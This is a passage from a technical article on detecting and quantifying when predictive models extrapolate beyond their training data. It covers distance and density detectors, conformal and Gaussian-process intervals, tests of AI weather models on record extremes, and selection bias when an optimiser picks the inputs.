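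An analyst can instead start from the largest acceptable error. Meyer and Pebesma fit a rising curve to the cross-validated errors at different values of the index, and the threshold is the index value where the curve reaches that error. To test the model at greater distances, they repeat cross-validation with fewer, larger clusters as folds. On the clustered map, this raised the highest usable threshold from 0.50 to 0.79. The method can't go beyond the largest distances within the training data, so it can't estimate the error at x = 30 in the running example.

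Such a curve predicts error much less reliably for single places than for a whole region. Across the 972 tasks, the R² between its predicted errors and the true errors inside the accepted region averaged only 0.21.

### Distance, density and true error

Schumacher and colleagues ran a similar simulation to test whether their density count, the number of training inputs within the threshold distance, predicts error better than the index. They sampled one simulated quantity at 100 places in Europe, first at random and then in ten clusters, and fitted a random forest to each sample.

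| Sampling | Cross-validated error | True error, whole map | True error, accepted region | Share of map accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 90.1% |
| Clustered | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.078 | 96.1% |

With random sampling, the true error over the whole map was twice the cross-validated error, and the difference came from the tenth of the map that the threshold rejected. The error there must have been about 0.3 to account for the difference. With clustered sampling, the cross-validated error matched the true error over the whole map but overestimated the error in the accepted region.

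Inside the accepted region, the density count predicted error better than the index did. The researchers used cross-validation to predict the average error at each level of the index or the count, then compared the predictions with the true averages. R² was 0.74 for the count and 0.57 for the index with random sampling, and 0.71 and 0.40 with clustered sampling. Places with few similar training inputs had errors above the cross-validated figure, even though the threshold accepted them. In some areas of the clustered map, however, predictions based on the count greatly overestimated the error.

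These results probably overstate how well both measures work. The simulated quantity was a clear function of the climate, so most of the error came from gaps in the data. If the features hardly determine the output, predictions can be poor even where training examples are plentiful, so Schumacher and colleagues warn that a high count doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. A prediction at a large distance from the training data can also be accurate, if the true relation happens to level off where a nearest-neighbour model does.

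### False alarms, detections and rare events

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm. Its detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that do, or 100% minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold raises both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

Suppose four familiar inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 3.5 and 6. A threshold of 3.2 detects both unfamiliar inputs but gives a false-alarm rate of 25%. A threshold of 5 gives no false alarms but detects only one unfamiliar input. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is here the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The unfamiliar input scores higher in 7 of the 8 pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.875. Random scores would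 give 0.5.

ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, so two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can perform differently at the threshold in use. Suppose detector A always recognises half of the unfamiliar inputs and scores the other half like familiar ones. Detector B's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of input, but average 0.95 standard deviations higher for unfamiliar ones. Both detectors have a ROC-AUC of 0.75. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, A detects about 52% of unfamiliar inputs and B about 24%.

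Neither rate tells an analyst how many alarms will be correct, because that also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

correct alarms = 95% of 100 = 95

false alarms = 5% of 9,900 = 495

The detector raises 590 alarms, of which only 16% are correct. If half of the inputs were unfamiliar, as in a balanced benchmark, 95% of the alarms would be correct. When only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the analyst would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1%, without losing detections, to make half the alarms correct. Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on how much work it takes to check them and how much harm a missed case would do.

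Setting the threshold at the 0.95 quantile gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%, provided that future familiar inputs resemble the cross-validation examples. An analyst needs unfamiliar examples to measure the detection rate, which the quantile doesn't fix.

### Holding out a cluster, a period or an extreme range

Analysts usually get unfamiliar examples by holding out a distinctive part of the training data. They fit the model and set the threshold using only the rest, then count how many of the held-out examples trigger an alarm. Because they know the correct outputs, they can also check whether the alarms coincide with large prediction errors.

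In the running example, an analyst could hold out x = 8, 9 and 10. The remaining inputs, 0 to 7, are one unit apart, so the analyst could set the alarm to sound for any input more than one unit from its nearest training input. It then sounds at 9 and 10 but not at 8. A nearest-neighbour model with k = 3 predicts 7.83 at all three, with errors of 3.4, 5.2 and 7.2, so the detector misses only the example with the smallest error. This result is encouraging for inputs up to about three units past the edge of the training data, but it doesn't show how the detector would do at x = 30, where the model's error is 62.

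*Clever Materials* (2026) lists tests that hold out data by time, by cluster or by the value of the property that a model predicts. Holding out the most recent years imitates a model's future use well, but the errors may also reflect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. Holding out extreme outputs tests whether a model can predict record values, though the inputs may be ordinary. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) describes a version of this test that takes the 500 materials with the rarest outputs, sorts them into 50 clusters and tests on one material from each, so that the test cases aren't all alike.

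A leave-one-cluster-out test uses an algorithm to group similar inputs, then holds out each group in turn. *Machine Learning for Electrode Materials* (2026) contrasts this with folds that contain some of every cluster, an easier test because the model has already been fitted to similar materials. The results also depend on how the inputs are clustered. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022), in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*, were concerned that clusters often differ greatly in size, and recommended transforming the features before clustering to separate the groups better.

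A held-out group can still be too similar to the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings*, held out materials in several ways. Errors were generally higher than with a random split, and holding out a whole family of materials or a group of the periodic table was hardest. Holding out chemical systems (particular combinations of elements) was the easiest of these tests, which they attribute to the same elements appearing in other combinations in the training data. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) raises a similar objection to clusters based on a material's overall structure, since materials in different clusters can share the same local arrangements of atoms.

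### A held-out-cluster test in materials science

*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used such tests to evaluate a density-based detector. The detector's score runs from 0, where training inputs are densest, to 1, where none is close enough to add to the density. The researchers tested it with four kinds of model and five datasets, four from materials science and one synthetic. They scored the predictions from random folds and held-out clusters together, and called a prediction reliable if its error was smaller than the average error of always predicting the mean output.

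The table shows their results for random forests at the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines the measures in the last two columns.

| Dataset | Reliable, all predictions | Reliable, accepted predictions | Share of reliable predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Synthetic data | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
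| Strength of steel | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |

The detector worked very well for diffusion, where filtering raised the share of reliable predictions from 57% to 96%. In the last three rows, the chosen threshold accepted almost every prediction, so the alarm was useless. The same happened in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. This failure is hard to see from the F1 score, because a detector that never raises an alarm on the superconductor data still scores 0.77.

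The density score did contain some information about the superconductors, and a stricter threshold could have used it. The area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of accepted predictions that are reliable against the share of reliable ones accepted, was 0.79. A detector with no information would have scored 0.62. (These areas aren't comparable with ROC-AUC, for which the corresponding figure is always 0.5.)

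Schultz and colleagues also sorted the predictions into ten groups by density score and compared the groups' average errors. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a threshold separated the reliable groups from the unreliable ones perfectly. This is good evidence that error tends to rise as density falls, but weaker evidence for the thresholds themselves, because the researchers chose each one using the same groups they tested it on, which they acknowledge can cause overfitting.

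In another test, the researchers checked whether the score could recognise unsuitable materials, such as noble gases for a model of diffusion in metals. They balanced the data so that half the materials were suitable. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the detector accepted 80% of the suitable materials, and 64% of the materials it accepted were suitable. These figures imply that it also accepted 45% of the unsuitable materials. If only one material in ten had been unsuitable, 94% of the materials the same detector accepted would have been suitable. To reach 95% on the balanced data, they had to lower the threshold so far that the detector rejected 80% of the suitable materials.

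### Signs of a bad detector

A detector's results are suspect if its developers tuned it on the same unfamiliar data they tested it on. Suppose they try 100 unrelated detectors on ten unfamiliar inputs, and each detector catches half of such inputs on average. There is about a 66% chance that at least one of the 100 catches nine or ten, and the developers would probably report that one. Tuning on one held-out cluster and testing on another avoids this problem and also shows whether the settings work on a different kind of unfamiliar input.

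High scores also mean little if the test cases were easy. In Schultz and colleagues' test on steel strength, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.99, but the unsuitable materials were just 15 alloys, ten of them based on copper or aluminium. On the more varied diffusion data, the area was 0.68, where 0.50 would mean no information. A useful test includes inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar, since they are the hardest to detect, but they do have to be unfamiliar. When Schultz and colleagues tried data without distinct clusters, the held-out examples were so similar to the rest that the test couldn't produce a usable threshold.

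The alarms may also be unrelated to the model's error. Suppose the detector for a house-price model includes each flat's listing number in its distance measure, but the model ignores that number. Listing numbers only go up, so eventually every new flat raises an alarm, even if it is otherwise almost identical to one in the training data. The detection rate on recent listings would be 100%, but the model's errors on them might be no larger than usual.

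To test a detector, an analyst can compare the model's errors on flagged and unflagged examples. In the detailed task from Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, their dissimilarity index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the error, and at 0.62 without weighting the features by importance. A single accurate prediction for a flagged input is no reason to distrust a detector, since the alarm indicates only that there is little evidence for the prediction. But if hundreds of flagged predictions are as accurate as the rest, the alarm is measuring a difference that doesn't matter to the model.

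## Checking whether the model's stated uncertainty grows where it should

A detector scores an input separately from the model, but many models also report their uncertainty as an interval or a probability. With most common methods, this stated uncertainty doesn't reliably grow as training data becomes sparse, so an analyst can't use it in place of a detector. The reason depends on how each method calculates its interval.

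A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Two identical flats may sell for different prices, and recording more sales of such flats will not change that. The price of a home of 4,000 square metres is uncertain because the training data contain nothing like it, and even a few sales of similar homes would reduce that uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro calls the first kind data uncertainty, or noise, and the second model uncertainty. Model uncertainty should be low where training examples are dense and higher where they are sparse, including in gaps in the middle of the data. In the linear model's interval, the "1" under the square root stands for the noise and the leverage h for the lack of data.

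A prediction interval that accounts only for noise can pass every test on inputs similar to the training data. The analyst therefore has to check how the interval's width changes as inputs get further from that data.

### Forests and ensembles

Software for random forests often builds an interval from the individual trees' predictions, so a 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. In the running example, each fully grown tree predicts, for any x from 10 upwards, the output of the example with the largest x in its own random sample. About 65% of the trees have the example at x = 10 in their sample and predict 15, 24% predict 13.05, 8% predict 11.2 and the rest predict less. The 90% interval is therefore 11.2 to 15 at both x = 10 and x = 3 million.

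Meyer and Pebesma plotted the intervals of a random forest and a linear model. The linear model's interval widened away from the training data, while the forest's stayed the same width. They add that quantile regression forests, which estimate percentiles from the training outputs instead of the trees' predictions, don't account for gaps in the training data either.

With neural networks, analysts often train the same network several times from different random starting weights and use the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. The spread of such an ensemble grows outside the training data only if its members disagree there. Suppose an analyst fits eleven straight lines in the running example, leaving out a different training point each time. At x = 30 their predictions range only from 42.9 to 45.4, yet all are about 30 too low. The three rules with zero training error predict 15,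 55 and 75 there, so an ensemble of them would have clearly shown that the prediction was uncertain. Its spread is wider entirely because the analyst allowed more varied rules.

### Gaussian processes

The interval of a Gaussian process with a local kernel does widen, up to a limit. For the noise-free example with the kernel e^(−|x − x′|/ℓ), the variance beyond x = 10 is

variance at x = τ² × (1 − e^(−2(x − 10)/ℓ))

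where τ² is the prior variance, the analyst's assumption about how far outputs stray from the prior mean before seeing any data. The variance is zero at x = 10 and approaches τ² farther out. With ℓ = 5, it has reached 55% of τ² at x = 12 and more than 99.9% at x = 30, and from then on the interval barely changes.

The analyst's choice of τ therefore sets the width of the interval far from the training data. Suppose τ is 5, roughly the standard deviation of the training outputs, and the prior mean is their average, 6.75. The 90% interval at x = 30 is then −1.3 to 15.1, but the true output is 75. The interval would include 75 only if τ were at least about 41. The eleven training points give no reason to choose a value that large, although someone who knew that the outputs could rise into the hundreds might well have chosen it.

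### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval. In its simplest form it takes four steps:

1. Set aside n calibration examples that played no part in fitting the model.
2. For each one, calculate a score, usually the absolute difference between the prediction and the true output.
3. For a 90% interval, sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
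4. Add this score to a new prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking. The interval therefore contains the true output at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. This guarantee is an average over inputs like those in the calibration examples.

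The running example has no spare data, so the line's eleven training errors serve as the calibration scores. The position of the score to use is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, rounded up to 11, and the eleventh score is the largest, 0.75. The interval's half-width is therefore 0.75 at every x, including x = 30, where the line's prediction is 30.75 too low.

The table gives the intervals from all four methods. The interval for the eleven lines is the full range of their predictions, and the other methods' intervals are 90% intervals.

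| x | True output | Forest | Eleven lines | Gaussian process | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 11.2 to 15 | 13.9 to 14.4 | 15 exactly | 13.5 to 15 |
| 12 | 19.2 | 11.2 to 15 | 16.8 to 17.5 | 6.2 to 18.4 | 16.5 to 18 |
| 30 | 75 | 11.2 to 15 | 42.9 to 45.4 | −1.3 to 15.1 | 43.5 to 45 |
| 300 | 4,800 | 11.2 to 15 | 434 to 464 | −1.5 to 15 | 448.5 to 450 |

An analyst who doesn't know the true curve can find this fault by holding out an extreme range, as in testing a detector. The line fitted only to inputs from 0 to 7 is 1.35x − 0.35, and its largest error on those inputs is 0.35. The eight scores give an 80% interval with a half-width of 0.35, but a 90% interval would need a ninth score. At x = 8, 9 and 10, the line is too low by 0.75, 1.25 and 1.85. The 80% interval should contain about four outputs in five, but it contains none of these three, and the misses grow with distance.

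### Reweighting for shifted inputs

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to covariate shift, where only the inputs change. Each calibration score gets a weight that depends on how much more common its input has become:

w(x) = density of new inputs at x ÷ density of training inputs at x

share of score i = w(xᵢ) ÷ (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

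The remaining share, w(x) ÷ (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to the new example's score. That score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The half-width is the smallest score at which the running total of shares reaches 90%.

Suppose an analyst calibrates a house-price model on 1,000 sales, 900 of small flats and 100 of large ones. A prediction interval with a half-width of $20,000 covers 95% of the small flats and 45% of the large ones, or 90% overall. In a new district, half the flats are large, so the same interval covers only 70%. To correct for this, the analyst gives each large flat in the calibration data a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each small one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, then widens the interval until it covers 90% of the new mixture. A half-width of $50,000 would be enough if it covered 99% of the small flats and 81% of the large ones. The 90% guarantee is still an average over both sizes,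 so the interval covers less than 90% of the large flats.

Reweighting also costs information. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration examples is

(Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

which is 360 for these 1,000 sales. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that the actual coverage then varies more from one calibration set to another. The analyst must also know the weights or estimate them from a sample of new inputs.

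None of this helps at x = 30. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that the guarantee requires new inputs to fall only where calibration inputs could have occurred. At x = 30 the training density is zero, so the weight is infinite, the unknown score gets the whole share and the interval covers every possible number, which is correct but not useful. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls reweighting the standard tool for this problem and also considers capping the weights. In the running example, a low enough cap would make the interval finite again, but its half-width would be at most 0.75. Reweighting can only use errors that the model has already made, and none of the line's errors so far is close to 30.

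### Bounds from an assumption about slopes

To get a finite interval that deserves any trust at x = 30, the analyst has to assume something about the region without data. Pfister and Bühlmann turn their assumption that the function is nowhere more extreme than in the observed region into upper and lower bounds. For one feature and an input x above the data, the version that limits slopes is

lower bound = largest value of f(x₀) + (smallest observed slope) × (x − x₀)

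upper bound = smallest value of f(x₀) + (largest observed slope) × (x − x₀)

where x₀ ranges over the observed region. Every x₀ gives a valid bound if the assumption is true, so the method keeps the tightest. With the true curve known from 0 to 10, the best x₀ is 10, which gives bounds of 17 and 19 at x = 12 and the same 35 and 55 as before at x = 30. They prove that the midpoint, here 45, is the prediction with the smallest worst-case error.

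The method builds a prediction interval by applying the lower bound to a low percentile of the output and the upper bound to a high percentile. With normal noise of one unit, the 90% interval at x = 30 is 33.4 to 56.6. Unlike a conformal guarantee, the guarantee for this interval holds at each input separately, as long as the percentiles obey the assumption. They don't in this example, and the interval misses 75, but it is still a much better warning than an interval of 43.5 to 45.

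The width of the bounds can also depend on the shape of the relation. In one illustration, a straight line fits two datasets about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but only the first relation is linear. Bounds built on a random forest's estimate stay narrow outside the first dataset but widen outside the second.

They also divide the gap between the bounds by the standard deviation of the noise:

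S(x) = (upper bound − lower bound) ÷ noise

A score S of 0 means the assumption determines the answer. If S is above 1, the lack of data may matter more than the noise. With one unit of noise, S is 2 at x = 12 and 20 at x = 30. Features that don't affect the output don't change S, so a flat with the highest listing number so far would not raise it. But if the analyst limits the curvature instead of the slope, S is 0 at x = 30, and it would be 0 even if the curvature changed at x = 11. S measures only the uncertainty that remains if the assumption is right, so someone still has to judge whether it is.

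### A network trained to score its own extrapolation

In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) built a neural network that outputs an extrapolation score with each prediction. They used flow matching, in which a network moves random numbers in small steps until they form a prediction. Standard training favours nearly straight paths, and the resulting network produces smooth paths and plausible predictions even for unfamiliar inputs.

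The method also makes small changes to familiar inputs throughout training, chosen to disturb the network as much as possible, and trains the network to follow a bent or unevenly paced path for the changed inputs. The score for a new input is the distance between its path and a straight line from the path's start to its end, averaged over the output's values and summed over the steps. Conformal prediction then sets the alarm threshold so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. This is a sounder use of conformal prediction than giving an interval at x = 30, because its guarantee covers only familiar inputs.

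They tested it on six-hour forecasts of surface temperature maps, inserting artificial hot spots into regions that had always been cold. The new score detected the altered maps with a ROC-AUC of 0.991 and missed 1.6% of them. Disagreement within a three-network ensemble was also informative, with a ROC-AUC of 0.863. On a simpler task, predicting movement along a spiral, the ensemble's ROC-AUC was 0.688 and the new score's was 0.998. The new method's forecasts for ordinary maps were about as accurate as those of a single standard network and slightly worse than the ensemble's.

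The score was less reliable for new kinds of input that resembled the training data. For a network trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, the score separated digits from pictures of clothing with a ROC-AUC of 0.955 to 0.987, but from Japanese characters with only 0.860 to 0.892. The score also depends on the altered inputs used in training, and producing them slows training.

### Record-breaking weather as a test

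Weather forecasting is a harder test because unusual inputs keep arriving and the outcome is known within days. AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre also runs the leading physics-based models.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet. They took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Because stronger storms have lower pressure, this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and a quarter of the samples overall. As a control, they removed a random quarter instead but kept the strong cyclones. They trained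 each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The two versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather and cyclone tracks. The control also forecast the intensity of Category 5 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong cyclones, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real storms went below 970. When that version started from an already strong storm, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

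Each of the five trained copies produced 51 forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 from slightly different starting conditions. All 255 forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days. An analyst who used the ensemble's spread to measure uncertainty would have seen broad agreement on a moderate storm. Tsakonas and colleagues cite this failure as a reason for their score, but they tested it on hot spots, not cyclones.

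Whether a storm was unfamiliar to the model depended on the type of storm as well as its pressure. The reduced training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these draw their energy from a different process and didn't help the model predict strong tropical cyclones. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed the strong cyclones of only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model predicted intensification for all the Category 5 storms in that ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. They studied one model and one kind of extreme, and they say it is speculation to extend the result to other models.

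Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in models trained on the full data. For every place and calendar month, they found the record heat, cold and wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then collected the cases that broke those records in 2018 and 2020. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These totals count one heatwave many times if it broke records in neighbouring places. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

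The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was better on the record-breaking cases at nearly all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap.

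### Why a single average forecast can mislead

Two papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Their main argument is that GraphCast and similar models minimise squared error, so their output approximates the average of all the ways the weather could develop. Suppose the local record is 40 °C and, on a certain kind of day, the possible temperatures are normally distributed with mean 38 and standard deviation 2. A perfect average forecast is always 38, so it never predicts a record, although 16% of such days will break the record. Those days average about 41 °C, 3 degrees above the forecast. Days above 42 °C average about 42.7, nearly 5 degrees above it. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast is ideal and involves no extrapolation.

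HRES is a single run of a physical model, not an average, so it can reach the extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference also matters between physics-based forecasts. In record-breaking cases, HRES was usually hotter than the average of the centre's physics-based ensemble and had a much smaller error. Few people would take the average's larger error as evidence that the ensemble can't extrapolate.

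Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast, not the observed weather, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. The averaging argument doesn't explain that result, because an ideal average forecast has no bias on cases chosen by its own value. But this test uses different cases for each model, so the comparison is less direct.

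According to both October papers, the better test is whether a forecast gives a record-breaking event a sensible probability. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, for forecasts of up to five days. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 or 0). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Applying a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble improved its score by 14%.

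| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | About 0.97 |

By this evidence the AI ensembles' stated uncertainty was wide enough for record heat, at least on average. (An ideal ensemble would also miss some, since the cases were chosen for being extreme.)

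The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are judged against. The table uses the centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. In 2022 that analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Judged against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. An older AI model, trained and started on ERA5, beat the physics-based ensemble when judged against ERA5 but did worst when judged against the operational analysis. Thermometer readings are a more neutral check. At 5,778 weather stations, the two AI ensembles improved the Brier score for records by 7% to 19%, but about half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

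*Beyond the record* tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also for 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. Its main score measures how good a forecast's probabilities are for values beyond the record, and it penalises false alarms as well as misses. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one for heat and 34–41% better for cold. By day ten, the advantage had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics-based one, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

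The paper then raised the threshold to two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes beyond the old record. The advantage for heat grew to 55–62%, but only 28 observed cases remained. Much of the gain also came from days without a record. The physics-based ensemble overestimated the probability of such extreme heat by a factor of about eight, so an AI ensemble could score well by forecasting it less often. Even with the old record as the threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from days when no record was broken. On days when a heat record was broken, its error over the full range of temperatures was 3% larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

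When the researchers repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, changing the reference data reversed the ranking for temperature. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors whichever reference they used. They therefore accept a persistent weakness on wind but not a general inability to extrapolate.

Local records are also a weak test of extrapolation, because a model may have learned from similar heat elsewhere, just as cyclones in one ocean helped FourCastNet with cyclones in another. The version of WeatherNext 2 in the 2022 forecast archive had training data up to 2021, so some of the records that Wessel and colleagues counted against a 1979–2017 baseline may already have been broken in its training data. *Beyond the record* avoids this by counting records up to 2021. Only the cyclone experiment removed all similar events from the training data. Averaging can't explain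 its result, because the two versions of FourCastNet differed only in their training data.

### What remains open for cyclones and extreme rain

Wessel and colleagues say that their study covers one variable in one year, and that forecasts of cyclones and extreme rain beyond the historical record remain an open question. Temperature varies smoothly and yields hundreds of thousands of test cases, whereas strong cyclones are few.

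*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational ones were more accurate than the physics-based ensemble, by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But their forecast intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, even after further training on the operational analysis. Good results on cyclones like those in the training data also don't show how well the ensembles would forecast a stronger one.

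A storm can be unfamiliar in its track as well as its intensity. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

Rain is harder to judge because the reference data are poor. Zhang and colleagues left it out because of regional biases in ERA5's rainfall. They do mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, possibly because the storm resembled past ones in other regions. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) included rain, and converted single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES into probabilities in the same way before scoring them. In most settings the AI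 forecasts, particularly those of GraphCast and FuXi, held more information about extremes than HRES did, even at record thresholds. *Beyond the record* cautions that this conversion is fitted to the same cases used to score it, so forecasters might not achieve the same gains on future records.

Withholding extreme storms from training, as Sun and colleagues did, would test rain forecasts more directly. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applies this test to a generator of artificial storms. The researchers removed 96 of the longest and most intense storm windows from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, and had the generator produce 32 versions of each from its first hours of rain. But they also set the generator to an extreme-storm mode, so the test checks whether it can produce a realistic extreme storm on request. A forecaster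 would first have to recognise from those early hours that an extreme storm was coming.

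## When an optimiser or an attacker chooses the input

People often choose an input because of what a model predicts for it, whereas the weather models received whatever inputs the atmosphere produced. A chemist might have a model score a million possible alloys and make the one with the highest score, or a fraudster might alter a loan application until the bank's model accepts it. An input chosen this way is more likely than one that arrives by chance to differ from the training data and to be scored too favourably.

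This section uses a different curve because the running example, y = x + 0.05x², keeps rising, so the largest x is the best. Suppose the training inputs are still 0 to 10, but the true relation is y = 3x − 0.1x². The output peaks at 22.5 when x = 15 and falls back to 0 at x = 30. The best-fitting line, 2x + 1.5, accounts for 98% of the variation in the training data, and its largest training error is 1.5. An optimiser, a procedure that searches for the input with the highest prediction, can choose any x from 0 to 30.

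| x | True output | Fitted line | One nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 21.5 | 20 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 31.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 41.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 61.5 | 20 |

Using the line, the optimiser picks x = 30, where the prediction is 61.5 but the true output is 0. It would pick the same input if it maximised the lower end of the line's 95% prediction interval, because that also keeps rising and reaches 55.8 at x = 30.

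The one-neighbour model predicts 20 for every x from 10 up, so it doesn't push the optimiser towards x = 30. But it also doesn't push the optimiser towards x = 10, where 20 is correct. If the optimiser breaks the tie at random, the true output averages 16.7, which is worse than the best training example.

### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

An optimiser that picks the candidate with the highest prediction tends to pick one the model overrates, even when the model's errors average zero. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true value of 10, and the model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction averages 13.2, but the true value of that candidate is still 10. With only ten candidates, the highest prediction averages 11.5.

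Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this excess the "selection tax". They prove that if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected excess when screening N candidates is at most

2σ × √(ln N)

The excess can grow at this rate, which is slow. Screening a million candidates instead of a thousand raises the bound by only 41%.

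Unfamiliar inputs make the problem much worse because their prediction errors are larger. Suppose 900 of the candidates are near the training data, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 100 are far away, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The highest prediction among the near candidates still averages about 13.2, but among the far ones it averages 22.5. The optimiser will therefore nearly always choose a far candidate, although only one in ten candidates is far away and those are no better than the rest. The line's error at x = 30 is worse still because it is systematic and grows with distance, so the theorem doesn't limit it.

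### Testing a model on the inputs it selects

A test on random inputs can miss this problem. Suppose a model badly overrates one candidate in 1,000. Each random test input would rarely be one of these, but if they also get the highest predictions, a search through 1,000 random candidates has a 63% chance of choosing one.

Ma and Zhao measured the effect on three tasks where they knew every candidate's true value. In one, the candidates were 1,152 settings for a boosted-tree program, and the true value was how well the program performed with them. They fitted ten ridge regressions to different samples of 120 settings. All ten overrated 28–33% of random candidates by more than 5% of the range of true values. As Ma and Zhao screened more candidates, four of the regressions almost always led them to choose an overrated one, five did so less than 1% of the time, and one did so 13% of the time.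 On a second task, two ridge regressions overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When Ma and Zhao screened 1,000 candidates, the first regression never led them to choose an overrated one, and the second always did.

Nearest-neighbour models overrated about a third of random candidates on the first task, but the share of overrated choices fell to zero as the search widened. This is probably because their predictions can't exceed the highest output they have stored. The measure counts only overrated choices, so it doesn't show whether the models found the best candidates.

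A conformal guarantee can fail in the same way. Ma and Zhao used 120 true evaluations to set a lower limit that should have failed for at most 20% of candidates. The guarantee held for random candidates, but the limit failed for up to 99% of selected ones.

They recommend testing the whole selection process instead:

1. Draw a pool of candidates as large as the one used in practice.
2. Let the model choose its favourite.
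3. Find the true value of that candidate.
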